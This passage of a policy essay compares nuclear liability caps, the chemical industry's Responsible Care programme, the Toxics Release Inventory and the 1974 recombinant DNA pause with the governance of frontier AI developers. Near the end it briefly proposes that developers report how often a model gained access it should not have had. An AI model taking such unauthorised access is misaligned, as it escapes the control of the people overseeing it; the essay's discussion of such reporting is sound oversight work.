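A 1965 update of WASH-740 raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, withheld the update from the public until 1973. In the meantime, Congress renewed the act with the same cap.

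Defenders of the act can argue that the risk has been justified so far, since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers roughly $71 million, far below the cap. But the history shows that an official warning can speed deployment if the government responds by taking over the financial risk. Anthropic has warned that insurers may also be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. A similar cap for AI developers would remove one of their few financial reasons to wait.

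### What happened when chemical companies promised to improve

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

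Responsible Care closely resembled today's AI safety frameworks. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

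King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members, and the rest were the comparison group. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that.

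The members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved no faster. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably contributed little to that reduction. The White House scorecard for AI companies had no such comparison group, so it could not show whether signing the pledge changed anything.

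King and Lenox were cautious about their result. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier, and emissions were only one of the programme's concerns. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants, but prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers might likewise be more reliable in keeping promises about faults that annoy their customers than about dangers to other people.

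King and Lenox suggested that the programme lacked penalties administered by "informed outsiders". They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American reactor operators inspect one another. The institute had twice given the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Since 1975, every reactor owner has also had to help cover the costs of a large accident at any owner's reactor, which gives operators a strong reason to watch each other.

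From 2005, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program required its members to have independent auditors certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but they would probably have detected a dramatic one.

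The likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and a plant could pass without meeting any particular limit on emissions. The trade association still promotes the audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 audited facilities and reports that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen 6 per cent since 2017, but gives no comparable figure for non-members.

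So outside checks can achieve very little if they cover procedures and nobody has to meet a standard. Illinois's planned audits of whether AI companies follow their own frameworks could have the same weakness.

### Making every factory publish its figures

Congress took a different approach after Bhopal. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but sets no penalty for reporting a large amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, so anyone can compare factories.

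Reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the inventory. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a further fall of 54 per cent between 1998 and 2023, though Borst (2025), in *EPA*, notes that releases rose by about 10 per cent in the last two of those years.

Pressure from investors may be one reason firms cut their emissions. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day their emissions figures were published later cut emissions more than their industry peers. If shame and falling share prices were enough to change a company's behavior, disclosure alone could perhaps change how AI companies behave.

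Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, doubted that publishing companies' toxic releases had lowered their share prices or been the main reason the releases fell. The figures for all companies come out on the same day, so any other news that day moves their shares together, but earlier studies had treated each company's fall as separate evidence. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant fall in the shares of oil companies. She also found that refineries released fewer toxic chemicals largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants, because equipment bought to meet a limit on one substance often catches another. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so there was no earlier trend to compare with.

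Refineries were cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Bui thought that publishing the inventory's figures most probably worked by giving state and local governments information they could use to regulate.

Part of the reported fall may also not have been real, because some companies changed how they estimated their releases and the EPA changed its instructions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors, which did not always show matching declines. It also checked both sets of data against Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of real measurements, in which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. The monitor readings followed a pattern of this kind, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests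 that the companies were not reporting accurate estimates.

Some errors overstated releases. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing thousands of pounds of chromium compounds a year. Boeing had counted the materials it bought without subtracting what stayed on its planes or in its filters. The EPA had asked about the figures, and Boeing had said they were accurate. ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk, and 29 per cent of the 109 that replied found errors. Almost all of the EPA's penalties are for failing to report, rather than for reporting wrongly.

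Companies can also respond by moving pollution to where they don't have to report it. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* describes the effects of a rule that has, since 2010, required American power plants emitting more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to disclose their emissions. The reporting plants cut their emission rates by about 7 per cent, but the reduction did not hold across whole companies, because some shifted emissions to exempt plants they also owned. AI developers could similarly avoid or postpone California's public report on a new model by letting only their own staff use the model.

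The inventory's main achievement was producing figures that regulators, journalists and economists could all use, and that even its critics relied on. There are no comparable figures for frontier AI.

### Why biologists paused

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some of their colleagues worried that if someone put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, the bacteria might escape the lab and spread cancer. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey virus after another scientist objected.

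In July 1974 Berg and ten others, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. No laboratory is known to have broken this moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They kept a few experiments off limits but agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

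The scientists put off experiments that promised fame, and any of them could have raced ahead of the others. But the pause was easier than the ones people now propose for AI. It had a planned end and covered only a narrow set of experiments, so everyone could carry on with other work. Few laboratories had the technique, and Cohen required any that asked for his key piece of bacterial DNA to promise not to use it for the dangerous experiments. The researchers would also have been the first people infected if an experiment had gone wrong.

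Most importantly, nearly all of the scientists depended on public money. Britain's Medical Research Council told those it funded to observe the moratorium. In the United States, Berg's committee had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, to consider writing rules. NIH issued them in June 1976, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. The threat was credible, since NIH took away some of Martin Cline's funding after the University of California, Los Angeles, researcher tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients in 1980.

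Even so, the funders' contribution to the original pause is hard to judge, because scientists began complying at once and the rules came later. The scientists sincerely feared both the danger and the prospect that politicians would regulate them if they did nothing. The funders probably mattered more in keeping people to the safeguards after the initial alarm passed.

Commercial competition soon tested those safeguards. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, although several said they would follow them. In 1977 university scientists racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and destroyed the results when they realised this broke the rules. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules barely restricted, and won the race in 1978. A pause among grant-funded scientists is therefore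 weak evidence about what companies would do with billions of dollars at stake.

### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

| | Outside checking | Penalties | Comparable measurements | Number of actors | Commercial stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear power, from 1957 | A regulator that also promoted the industry | Licences at risk, but liability capped | Few; accident odds were guesses | Dozens of companies | High |
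| Responsible Care, from 1989 | None at first; auditors of procedures from 2005 | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | Yes, through the Toxics Release Inventory | Over 100 member firms | High |
| Toxics Release Inventory, from 1987 | Light | Mainly for not reporting | Yes, with errors | Thousands of factories | Moderate |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Fellow scientists and funders | Possible loss of grants | No, but clear categories of experiment | Few laboratories | Low at first |
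| Frontier AI, 2026 | Some, mostly by invitation | Small fines in America, larger in Europe | For capability, hardly for risk | A handful of leaders | Very high |

These four cases are famous examples rather than a representative sample. With five conditions and only four cases, no one can tell which condition made the difference, especially since several tend to occur together. Asilomar is well known partly because it worked, and scientists may have called for many other pauses that their colleagues ignored and few people have written about. The findings about chemical plants are firmer because they come from comparing thousands of plants within one industry.

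Frontier AI most clearly meets the condition of having a small number of actors. The companies could meet in one room, as the biologists did. But they are spread across rival countries, and one refusal can prevent an agreement, as Szilard found with Joliot. Outside checking has begun, and METR's reviewers go further than the chemical industry's auditors by judging the risk itself, but they cannot penalise anyone.

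Comparable measurements would be the easiest condition to add. Governments could require each developer to report the same few facts, such as the date staff first used a model, the date of its release and the number of times the model gained access it should not have had. A company that searches harder will find more incidents, so inspectors would have to check how hard each company had looked as well as what it found.

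AI differs most from the Asilomar case in its funding. No funder is like NIH, which paid for most of the work and could stop paying a laboratory that broke the rules. Chip makers and cloud companies come closest, since developers can't train frontier models without them, but they earn more when developers train more. Google, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, also builds competing models, so Anthropic would have good reason to distrust it as an enforcer.
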